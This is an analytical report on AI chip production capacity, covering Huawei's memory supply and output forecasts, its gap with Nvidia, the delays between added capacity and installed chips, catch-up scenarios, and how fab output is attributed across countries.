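Even that may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei is shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the supplier. The supplier could be CXMT or XMC, in which case domestic production has gone better than it appears. The memory could also be foreign, sold under a Huawei label.

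### How Huawei could make 1.5 million chips

If Chinese-made HBM was enough for only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, the rest needed memory from other sources. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory could support. In the table's last column, each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, and the rest of Epoch AI's total is attributed to the older 910C.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
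|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Half the chips don't use HBM, so the HBM shortage doesn't limit their production. The 950PR probably uses something close to the low-power memory found in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. This memory is slower, delivering 1.6 terabytes a second compared with 4 terabytes a second for the memory in the 950DT, which has the same logic dies.

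Memory speed matters more for some tasks than others. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data transfer to and from memory. It then produces the answer one piece at a time, and must read much of the model from memory again for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, so Patel and colleagues' dismissal of slower memory as unsuitable for leading models seems too strong for this chip. But the H100-equivalents in the table ignore memory speed, so they overstate the 950PR's capability.

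The scarcest-input rule holds only for a given chip design, because a designer who is short of one input can use less of it and accept a worse chip. Even Nvidia plans to reduce the memory in its next flagship chip because of the shortage. An estimate of production capacity that assumes a fixed design will be too low if engineers have time to change it.

The estimate for smuggled HBM is the least certain. Epoch AI looked at the monthly sales of two distributors suspected of supplying China, treated unusually high sales as smuggling, and divided their value by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Wang and colleagues describe another route, in which companies ship partly assembled modules that the rules still allow into China, and someone there removes the HBM and puts it on a Chinese chip. Epoch AI's method would miss most of this HBM.

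### Components in store

The second row of the table, 430,000 chips, comes from memory that foreign companies made years earlier. Stocked components like these are easy to miss because they count as neither installed chips nor production capacity. They can't compute anything until somebody packages them, and they run out. But a country that has them can make more chips for a year or two than its own factories could support.

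Huawei obtained both main inputs. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 it got about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a shell company called Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. That would be enough for 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies each, or 2.9 million 910Bs, which have one.

The memory came mostly from Samsung. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates, Samsung sold China about 7 million stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China accumulated 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. They blame the rush partly on months of press reports about the coming rule, from which buyers learned what to stock up on.

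Such a large purchase was visible in data from outside China. In the last quarter of 2024, the four big American designers used only 64% of the world's HBM, leaving $2.65 billion worth for everyone else. The next quarter, that remainder fell to about $940 million. Samsung's December sales would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so they explain much of the difference. Epoch AI warns that the remainder also includes estimation errors, and that quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones. Still, a rival might be able to use sellers' data in this way to detect hoarding that the buyer doesn't disclose.

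It's possible to follow the stockpile down to what was left for 2026:

- 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each make 208 million gigabytes, of which Epoch AI assumes 80%, or 166 million, went to Huawei.
- Huawei used about 122 million gigabytes for the chips it made in late 2024 and 2025, including memory lost in failed packages.
- The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs, again allowing for failures.

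Smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile during 2025, so Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips to reach 430,000. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If that is right, Huawei's production of chips with HBM will then be limited by how much HBM Chinese factories and smugglers can supply.

American companies keep stocks too, but for ordinary business reasons, and the stocks appear in their accounts. In January 2026, Nvidia held inventory worth $21.4 billion at cost, including $3.8 billion of raw materials, much of it probably HBM, and $8.8 billion of unfinished products. Reuters had reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 finished H200 chips at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. An H200 has the same raw computing speed as an H100, so these unsold chips had about four fifths of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

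### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Few people outside Huawei know more about its production than the US government, which has restricted the company's suppliers since 2019. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's Ascend chip "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as Colaco reported. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. He also warned them against a false sense of security.

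The later estimates are all about four times as high. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 chips for the year and wrote that the 200,000 figure was far too low. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipped, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC's figure is the most valuable of the three because it counts shipments, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis share many of their inputs.

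Kessler may have used "capacity" to mean only chips made entirely from new Chinese components. In that case, 200,000 may have been too high, since CXMT was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of the year. Most of Huawei's 2025 production relied on foreign memory, and much of it on dies from TSMC. But Kessler's figure is hard to defend as a forecast of how many chips China would receive, which is presumably what the lawmakers wanted to know.

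Patel and colleagues also underestimated Huawei's output for 2026. They expected it to be unable to make even a million chips without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects to ship that many. Their forecast for chips with Chinese-made HBM was close, at 250,000 to 300,000 against Epoch AI's 240,000, though the agreement is weaker evidence because Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's wafer figures. Their total was too low because they thought the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and didn't expect Huawei to build half its chips without HBM.

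Both forecasts were too low because Huawei found components that a survey of Chinese factories wouldn't have included, or changed its chips to need fewer of them. Fabs had little to do with either error. An estimate based only on domestic capacity is probably best read as the level output would fall to if the stockpiles ran out, smuggling stopped and the chip designs stayed the same.

### The gap between Huawei and Nvidia

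Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's 880,000, which includes chips using memory from any source, is less than 4% of that, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large.

Epoch AI splits this gap into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

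gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Multiplying these gives Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total computing power. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as CXMT expands and its yields improve. Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, because its chips improve faster than Huawei's, so the overall gap in 2028 is about 100-fold.

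The total only halves, but its cause changes almost completely. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, and enough dies to go with it, it could make more than a third as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but only a ninth as much in 2028. Memory is therefore the better target for limiting China's output this year, but it matters less later in the decade.

The performance gap exists mainly because US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon in each package. China is relatively strong in packaging because its companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import many of the necessary machines. But larger packages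 fail more often, and each failure wastes more good components.

These forecasts involve a lot of guesswork. The 9-fold figure depends heavily on the memory in Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip, for which reported figures range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If each chip had twice that much, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be roughly half as large. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM remains Huawei's scarcest input through 2028, so a shortage of packaging or logic would make its estimates for Huawei too high.

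The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Measured by total memory speed, it is about 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028. Huawei's chips have fast memory for the amount of arithmetic they can do, so they come closer to Nvidia's at tasks that depend on memory speed.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is much more certain than the size of that lead. Epoch AI modeled a scenario in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output was still only about 11% of Nvidia's. In another scenario, China made 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, which is more than analysts forecast, and used 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

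Huawei could also get more out of scarce memory by pairing each gigabyte with more logic, as Nvidia may do with the Rubin Ultra. Each chip would then need more or larger dies. If Huawei did this on a large scale, SMIC's wafers could become the scarcest input again, and an estimate of China's capacity would have to start from SMIC's output and yields.

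## How quickly production capacity becomes installed chips

Chipmaking capacity adds to a country's computing power only once the chips are running in a data centre. The conversion time is the delay between a decision to make more chips and when they start running. It can be a few weeks if the chips are already finished, or more than four years if the country must first develop the machines to make them.

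### From a decision to a working chip

The table lists seven starting points, from fastest to slowest. The times assume that a data centre with power is ready, which is often not the case.

| What the country already has | What it still has to do | Time until the extra chips are working |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Install them | Weeks to 3 months |
| Logic dies and memory in store | Package, test and install | Under 6 months at TSMC's pace |
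| AI chip lines with room for more wafers | Start more wafers | 3–6 months at TSMC's pace, 5–11 at Huawei's |
| Logic lines making phone or computer processors | Change the photomasks, then start wafers | At least as long as the row above |
| A fab with space for more machines | Buy, install and tune the machines | 1–2 years |
| A site and money | Build a fab or memory plant | 2–5 years |
| No access to advanced lithography | Develop the machines | For China, probably after 2030 |

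Installation is the shortest step. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Since chipmakers can record a sale well before delivery, Epoch AI considers delays of one or two quarters between sale and service. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these would have been in service if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Even with the shorter delay, the 4 million H100-equivalents sold but not yet in service were about twice China's whole stock at the time, including smuggled chips.

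Governments can also delay shipments of finished chips. The United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026, but months later none had shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The US government required buyers to use the chips inside China, but China had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware abroad.

A country that has stockpiled dies and memory can make chips from them without waiting for wafer fabrication. JP Morgan estimates that TSMC takes about three months to go from wafer start to packaged chip on processes similar to SMIC's, according to Tom's Hardware. Packaging takes only part of that time, so the first chips from a stockpile could be ready quite soon. Using up the whole stockpile takes longer. Huawei, for example, had its foreign high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to last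 into 2026.

For Huawei chips that start as blank wafers, JP Morgan estimates a delay of about eight months, while Epoch AI assumes five. Both may be right, because JP Morgan's figure is for SMIC's logic wafers and Epoch AI applies its figure to memory wafers. A chip can't be finished until its slowest part arrives, so eight months is the safer assumption when Huawei has no dies in stock. SMIC is probably slower than TSMC partly because it can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines. It has to print its finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer.

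Switching a logic line from phone processors to AI chips requires no new building and few new machines if the AI chip's design already suits the line's process. The fab loads different photomasks and starts new wafers, and the first AI chips are finished at least one full production cycle later. Switching ordinary memory lines to HBM takes longer because, as CXMT's case showed, the factory needs extra machines for drilling and stacking.

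Adding machines to existing fabs takes a year or two to raise output substantially. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month to 30,000 during 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to make five times as many advanced wafers within two years, reaching 100,000 a month, and half a million a month by 2030. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC would only need to slightly more than double its output to reach 100,000. SemiAnalysis forecast 80,000 for the end of 2027.

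New factories take even longer. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years later. Memory makers may be faster, but funding alone doesn't seem to be enough to get a plant built in under two years. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, even though some customers have offered to pay for new lines.

The last row of the table is different because China can make AI chips without advanced lithography, though with less computing power per wafer. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive after 2030, which would limit SMIC to a 5-nanometre-class process until at least the end of the decade. Huawei's workaround is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to use it first in phone processors and only in 2030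 in an Ascend chip.

Huawei has a good reason to start with phones. At the yields assumed earlier for SMIC, both dies would be good in about half of two-die stacks of phone dies (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), but in only about 1% of stacks of dies near the maximum size. Testing dies before stacking them would help, but LogicFolding is unlikely to make up for the lack of lithography machines soon.

### Waiting for a data centre

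Companies can build data centres while fabs make the chips, so the two delays overlap. The slower one sets the date:

time to service = the longer of (time to make the chips, time to build and power the data centre) + installation

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a typical large AI data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, and two to three years in most of the other countries studied. These are averages over projects that vary a lot, and the Emirati figure doesn't allow for delays caused by the war in Iran.

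The fastest projects take about half as long. Builders began putting up the walls of OpenAI's first two data centre buildings in Abilene, Texas, in September 2024, and both were operating 12 months later. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest project Cleanview had measured. The first Nvidia chips arrived in June 2025, about three months before the buildings opened. By December, about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running there, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

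When satellite images show that a building's roof is complete, Epoch AI assumes it will take another 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there by then, it pushes back its estimate of when the building will be ready.

These delays may matter more in a surge than in normal times. Chips are the most expensive part of a data centre, so companies usually take delivery of them near the end of construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to have the data centre ready on time. But if they commit to chip deliveries years ahead and the power connection is late, the chips could end up in warehouses.

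A government that suddenly doubled chip production would be in a similar position. Suppose its fabs could deliver the extra chips in six months, but nobody had planned any buildings for them. At the average American pace, the data centres would be ready about a year and a half after the chips. A country that wants to be able to add installed chips quickly therefore needs spare buildings and electricity as well as spare wafers. The new chips could also replace older ones in existing data centres, but the country would then lose the older chips' computing power.

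### What a surge adds, and when

A fab that is already running has wafers at every stage of production. Finished chips come off the end every day, even though each one took months to make. Extra wafers started today have to go through all those stages first. So a country's existing output arrives without a pause, and only the increase is late:

chips added in time R = F × R + E × (R − L)

F is current yearly output, E is the extra yearly output from the surge, and L is the lag in years before the extra chips enter service. R can be any period, such as the time before a rival's response takes effect. If R is shorter than L, the second term is zero.

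Suppose Huawei decided to double its 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents and found all the components and data centres it needed. The table compares a long lag of 11 months (eight to make the chips and three to install them) with a short lag of six months (five to make them and one to install them).

| Time since the decision | From existing output | Extra, with an 11-month lag | Extra, with a 6-month lag |
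|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 440,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 880,000 | 70,000 | 440,000 |
| 18 months | 1.3 million | 510,000 | 880,000 |
| 24 months | 1.8 million | 950,000 | 1.3 million |

After six months, the surge has added nothing under either assumption. After a year, doubling production has added either 8% or 50% to what Huawei would have delivered anyway. Estimates of how fast China could surge in the first year therefore depend heavily on whether one uses Epoch AI's figure of five months or JP Morgan's figure of eight. The difference matters much less by the end of the second year.

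Over periods shorter than the lag between expanding production and installing the chips, only existing output matters. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, it produces as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei does in a year. No production increase that Huawei could begin today would change the balance between the two companies by next spring.

The example favors Huawei by treating the lag as a single number. Each input has its own lag, and the extra chips can't be finished until the slowest input arrives. SMIC could probably supply the dies in about eight months by switching over production lines that make phone chips. To make extra HBM in China, CXMT would first need new machines, which could take a year or more, and then another five months to process the wafers. Huawei could therefore probably increase production fastest for the Ascend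 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. It could also save time by stockpiling dies and memory in advance, as it did in 2024, although the dies would become outdated in storage.

The formula also assumes that the extra output begins at full strength, but factories take months to reach that level. If the extra output rises steadily over a period T, factories produce only half as much of it during that time as they would at full strength, so once the increase is complete the second term becomes E × (R − L − T/2).

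Epoch AI cut its estimate of Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM to a quarter of the earlier figure because of this effect and the five-month lag. Chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 use memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT raised its HBM wafer starts steadily during 2026, the average over those twelve months was about 9,000 a month, less than a third of the year-end rate.

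A halt to production also has a lag, because chips already being made would still come out over the following months. The number of chips in production is the rate of output multiplied by the time each chip takes to make. At an eight-month cycle, Huawei would have nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents in production. Nvidia, at three months, would have nearly 6 million, about three times China's entire stock at the end of 2025. If both countries stopped starting new wafers on the same day, most of the chips still to come would be American.

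### How much of the stock is less than a year old

For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so the sum for next year's stock becomes very simple:

next year's stock = this year's stock + output − retirements

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Suppose this had always been the growth rate and nobody had ever retired a chip. If the world made 100 units of computing power this year, it made 40 last year, 16 the year before, then 6.4, and so on. All of these add up to 167 units, so this year's 100 are 60% of the stock. In general:

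share of the stock less than a year old = 1 − 1/g

Here g is the yearly growth factor.

The stock also has a fixed relation to the current rate of output. Because output grows throughout the year, factories are producing faster in December than the year's total suggests. In this example, the December rate is 153 units a year, so the stock of 167 equals about 1.1 years of current output. The exact formula is:

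stock = current yearly output ÷ ln g

The natural logarithm, ln, of 2.5 is about 0.92, and 1 ÷ 0.92 is about 1.1.

Output hasn't always grown at the same rate. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the old stock is smaller than the formula assumes, and the formula should slightly underestimate how fast the stock is growing. Starting from the actual stock corrects for this. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025. If it was 1 at the start of that year, it was 3 at the end, and factories had added 2. If they added 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 5, the stock would reach 8, about 2.7 times its size at the start of the year.

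*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) puts the measured growth in total computing power at 2.6-fold, close to the calculated figure. This confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying data, because all these numbers come from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. If Epoch AI had missed a large group of chips every year, the growth rates would look the same.

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth may be slowing, but it wasn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

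Even if chip output stopped growing, the stock of installed chips would keep growing for years. After growth of 2.5-fold a year, another year of output at today's rate would add 92% to the stock, and a second year would add 48% to the new total. A slowdown in chipmaking therefore shows up late and gradually in a count of installed chips.

Because most of the stock is so new, it's tempting to treat installed chips as a stand-in for production capacity. This works when two countries use the chips they make and have been expanding at the same rate. Each then has the same number of years' output in stock, so a country with twice the stock also has twice the output. But the relation changes a lot with the growth rate:

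| Yearly growth in output | Share of stock less than a year old | Stock, in years of current output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 17% | 5.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | 83% | 0.6 |

Two countries with the same number of installed chips can have very different production rates. If each had a million H100-equivalents, but one country's stock had been growing 1.2-fold a year and the other's 2.5-fold, the first would now be making about 180,000 a year and the second about 920,000, five times as many.

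Because of trade, a country's installed chips are not a reliable measure of its chipmaking capacity. China's stock at the end of 2025, for example, was a poor guide to what its factories could produce, since much of it was smuggled, imported or made with foreign parts.

Computing output can also jump with the same number of wafers, because better chips get more computing power from the same silicon. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their total computing power doubled. The rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. A forecast based on the stock of older chips or the number of wafer lines would have missed this.

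### Catching up with a frozen rival

Suppose the United States stopped adding AI chips while China continued. How long would China need to catch up?

The end of 2025 is the last date with a reasonable count for both countries. The world then had about 21 million H100-equivalents. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States, which puts the US total at roughly 15 million. China had about 1.9 million, including the central estimate for smuggled chips, so the gap was about 13 million.

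At Huawei's 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, China would need 15 years to close the gap. Epoch AI assumes Huawei provides about 80% of the country's domestic AI computing power. Including China's other chip designers would raise output to 1.1 million a year and cut the time to 12 years. But much of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that is running out. Without it, Huawei would produce about 500,000 a year, and catching up would take 26 years.

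In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, China would close the same gap in 9 to 13 months.

A freeze in December 2026 would leave China much further behind, because the American stock has grown so much since the last count. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026 and the United States took 78% of the new computing power, as it did in the first half of the year, it would now have about 41 million. China might have 4 million. These are projections, but even a large error wouldn't change the result much:

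| Date of the US freeze | Gap | At Huawei's 2026 rate | At the optimistic 2030 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 13 million | 15 years | 9–13 months |
| End of 2026 | 37 million | 42 years | 2–3 years |

Both columns assume that China has the stated output from the first day. To reach the 2030 rate, China would have to raise its HBM wafer starts 18-fold from the level at the end of 2026 and find enough logic dies and packaging to match. So the last column leaves out most of the time China would need.

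A rough scenario can account for the time needed to increase output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese-made HBM. Suppose it makes the same number in 2027, then 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, for a total of 21 million over the four years. If the United States had frozen its stock at the end of 2025, China would pass it around the middle of 2030. If it froze its stock at the end of 2026, China would pass it early in 2032, assuming output stayed at 15 million a year.

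On this path, China closes only a sixth of the 37 million gap in the first three years, then closes the rest in a little over two. Installed chip counts would show very little change until 2030, but by 2027 or 2028 CXMT's orders for new machines would already have shown that the gap would later close faster.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the optimistic scenario is a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that the only chip Huawei makes in 2030 is the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, and that this chip doubles the performance of the previous generation. If either assumption is too generous, catching up would take longer. The example is still useful because it shows how little one can infer about the outcome from the present stock. China's stock is the same in both columns, but its catch-up time differs by a factor of 14 to 20.

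### What age does to a frozen stock

So far the frozen American stock has lasted forever. Real chips fail, and their owners retire them. If a fixed share r of the stock stops working each year and nobody replaces it:

stock after n years = starting stock × (1 − r)ⁿ

At a loss of 5% a year, 60% of the stock is left after ten years. At 10% a year, only 35% is left.

The right value for r over ten years is still uncertain because very few AI chips are that old. If output has grown 2.5-fold a year, the average unit of the world's computing power is only about 1.1 years old, and 1% of the total is more than five years old. Cloud companies expect chips to last for some time, and Epoch AI notes that the chips OpenAI rents on long contracts stay in its fleet for several years. But a frozen stock, with no new chips added, would get a year older every year, and failures late in a chip's life may be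 more common than today's young fleet suggests.

When power is scarce, owners may also replace working chips with ones that do more with the same electricity. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the previous generation. With gains that large, owners will probably retire many chips long before they break. A freeze would remove this reason to retire them because there would be nothing better to install, so today's retirement rates could overstate how quickly chips would leave service in the early years of a freeze.

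Whether chip ageing helps China catch up depends on whether the United States can replace the chips it loses. The table again uses the freeze at the end of 2025, and assumes that China adds 880,000 H100-equivalents a year and that both countries lose the same share of their chips.

| Share lost each year | Time for China to catch up if the US replaces nothing | If the US replaces every loss |
|---|---|---|
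| 0% | 15 years | 15 years |
| 5% | 11 years | 39 years |
| 10% | 9 years | Never |

If the United States replaces no chips, ageing substantially shortens the time the other country needs to catch up, because the larger US stock loses more chips each year. If each country loses 10% of its chips a year, their stocks are equal after nine years at about 6 million H100-equivalents each, less than half of what the United States started with.

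If the United States does replace its losses, China may never catch up at this rate of output. China's chips fail too, and eventually it would need all its new chips to replace the failed ones. With 10% lost each year, a country that makes 880,000 a year can never have more than about 8 million in service. Production capacity therefore limits how large a stock a country can keep, as well as how fast it can build one. Keeping 15 million in service at the same rate of loss would take 1.5 million replacements a year, which is more than Huawei's total output in 2026.

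A stock of chips that gets no additions can become more useful even as it shrinks, because software improves. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack, answering users at the same speed, produced almost five times as much text with one software package as with another. A country that could add no hardware would have a strong incentive to look for such gains. But its rival could use many of the same improvements, so they would raise both countries' capabilities more than they would shift the balance between them.

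The effect of any real freeze would depend heavily on its rules for replacing chips. Nvidia's 2026 output averages almost four H100-equivalents per chip. If a country had only H100s and could replace broken chips one for one, swapping a tenth of its H100s for 2026 models would raise its computing power by 29% without increasing its number of chips.

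## Chipmaking capacity located in one country and controlled by another

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, but factories in East Asia made nearly all of it. A ranking of countries by factory location would therefore differ greatly from a ranking by installed chips. Taiwan would come first in advanced logic. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips, while the United States had none in 2022. South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, would lead in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it among the US allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The Netherlands would score zero, although no fab can print the finest patterns without Dutch machines.

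Before a government can compare its production capacity with a rival's, it has to decide whose capacity TSMC's is.

### Four rules

There are at least four ways to assign a factory's output to a country:

- Territory: the country where the factory stands.
- Headquarters: the country where the factory's owner is based.
- Customer: the country whose companies design and buy the chips.
- Veto: any country whose government could stop production, for example by withholding machines or software.

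Liu and Turobov, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, apply the territory and headquarters rules to the whole AI supply chain, which they divide into 137 inputs, from helium to data centres. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of these inputs, but only one comes from Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one input, but four come from Vietnamese territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. These totals measure how many kinds of input a country supplies, not how much of each. An input counts once however many of a country's companies supply it, so a country with one small fab could get the same credit for that input as a country with twenty huge ones.

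The two rules also produce different results for the supplies that chipmakers buy. Liang and Wang (2026), in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, report on an industry study of the roughly $27 billion that the US chip industry spends each year on equipment and materials. Companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan receive 95% of the money, but only 68% of the goods come from factories in those places. At least $7 billion of the supplies bought from these companies each year are therefore made elsewhere.

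An Nvidia Blackwell chip bought by an American cloud company contains logic dies that TSMC makes in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML, and memory that SK Hynix makes in South Korea. TSMC joins the parts in Taiwan.

| Rule | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Logic and packaging | Memory | Nothing | Nothing |
| Headquarters | Logic and packaging | Memory | Nothing | Nothing |
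| Customer | Nothing | Nothing | The whole chip | Nothing |
| Veto | The whole chip | The whole chip | The whole chip | The whole chip |

Counting by territory and counting by headquarters give the same result here only because both manufacturers produce in their home countries. If TSMC made the same logic dies in Arizona, they would count as American by territory but still as Taiwanese by headquarters. Conversely, Micron is an American company with large memory plants in Taiwan and Japan.

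Under either rule, credit for a chip also has to be divided among the countries that make its parts. If it is divided by cost, South Korea would get a much larger share than Taiwan's fabs, because the memory costs several times as much as the logic dies. But neither country could make the chip alone, so the percentages are a poor guide to what either could do in a crisis.

The customer rule is the best guide to where next year's chips will go, but it needs some care when the designer and the buyer are in different countries. If a Japanese company bought an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the chip would add to Japan's installed stock, but Nvidia and the US government would still have considerable influence over whether Japan got another.

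The veto rule can't be used to add up capacity across countries. If all four countries in the table claimed Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents, their combined total would be 92 million.

### What a veto is worth

The US restricts foreign factories that make chips for Huawei under the foreign direct product rule. Law in Action, a legal blog, explains that this rule lets Washington regulate any foreign-made goods if US technology, software or equipment went into them. Nearly every advanced fab depends on some American equipment. Even ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

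The November 2026 rule on remote access also tightened this control over factories. A fab or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on a list of approved or authorised companies, or the factory can rebut the presumption in one of a few permitted ways. The new rule narrows those options, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that this gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that try to use advanced factories in third countries.

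Under the same rule, shipping an advanced AI chip to Malaysia now requires a licence, but a buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States is exempt if the seller files certain reports. So Washington treats an American or Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia more or less as if it were in the company's home country.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the gap between American and Chinese computing power in 2027 would widen from 6-fold to 12-fold if Washington strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and rented chips and withdrew the licences for H200 sales to China. All three measures restrict access to finished chips, so the estimate doesn't show how much difference the veto over factories makes.

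A foreign veto over factories can be evaded, as when Huawei got dies from TSMC through a shell company. It can also take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, TSMC could keep using its existing ones until they needed parts or service that only ASML could provide, so the ban would slow expansion long before it reduced current output.

China also has some veto power. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers originate in China, which also has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Crediting production to every country that could disrupt it would mean crediting China with Nvidia's chips, which is clearly not what anyone means by China's production capacity. A sensible veto rule would have to depend on how long a factory could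 keep running without the missing input, which few people outside the companies know.

### What American factories can make

TSMC is building most of the new American capacity for advanced AI chips, on a site in Phoenix, Arizona. By December 2026 it had started work on five fabs:

| Fab | State of progress |
|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits |
| Second | Machines due from late 2026, volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027 |
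| Third | Machines due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December 2026, no public production date |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives most of the dates for the first four fabs. *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives the dates for 3-nanometre production and the fifth fab. If the third fab takes as long as the second to go from first machines to volume production, it will reach volume production in the second half of 2028.

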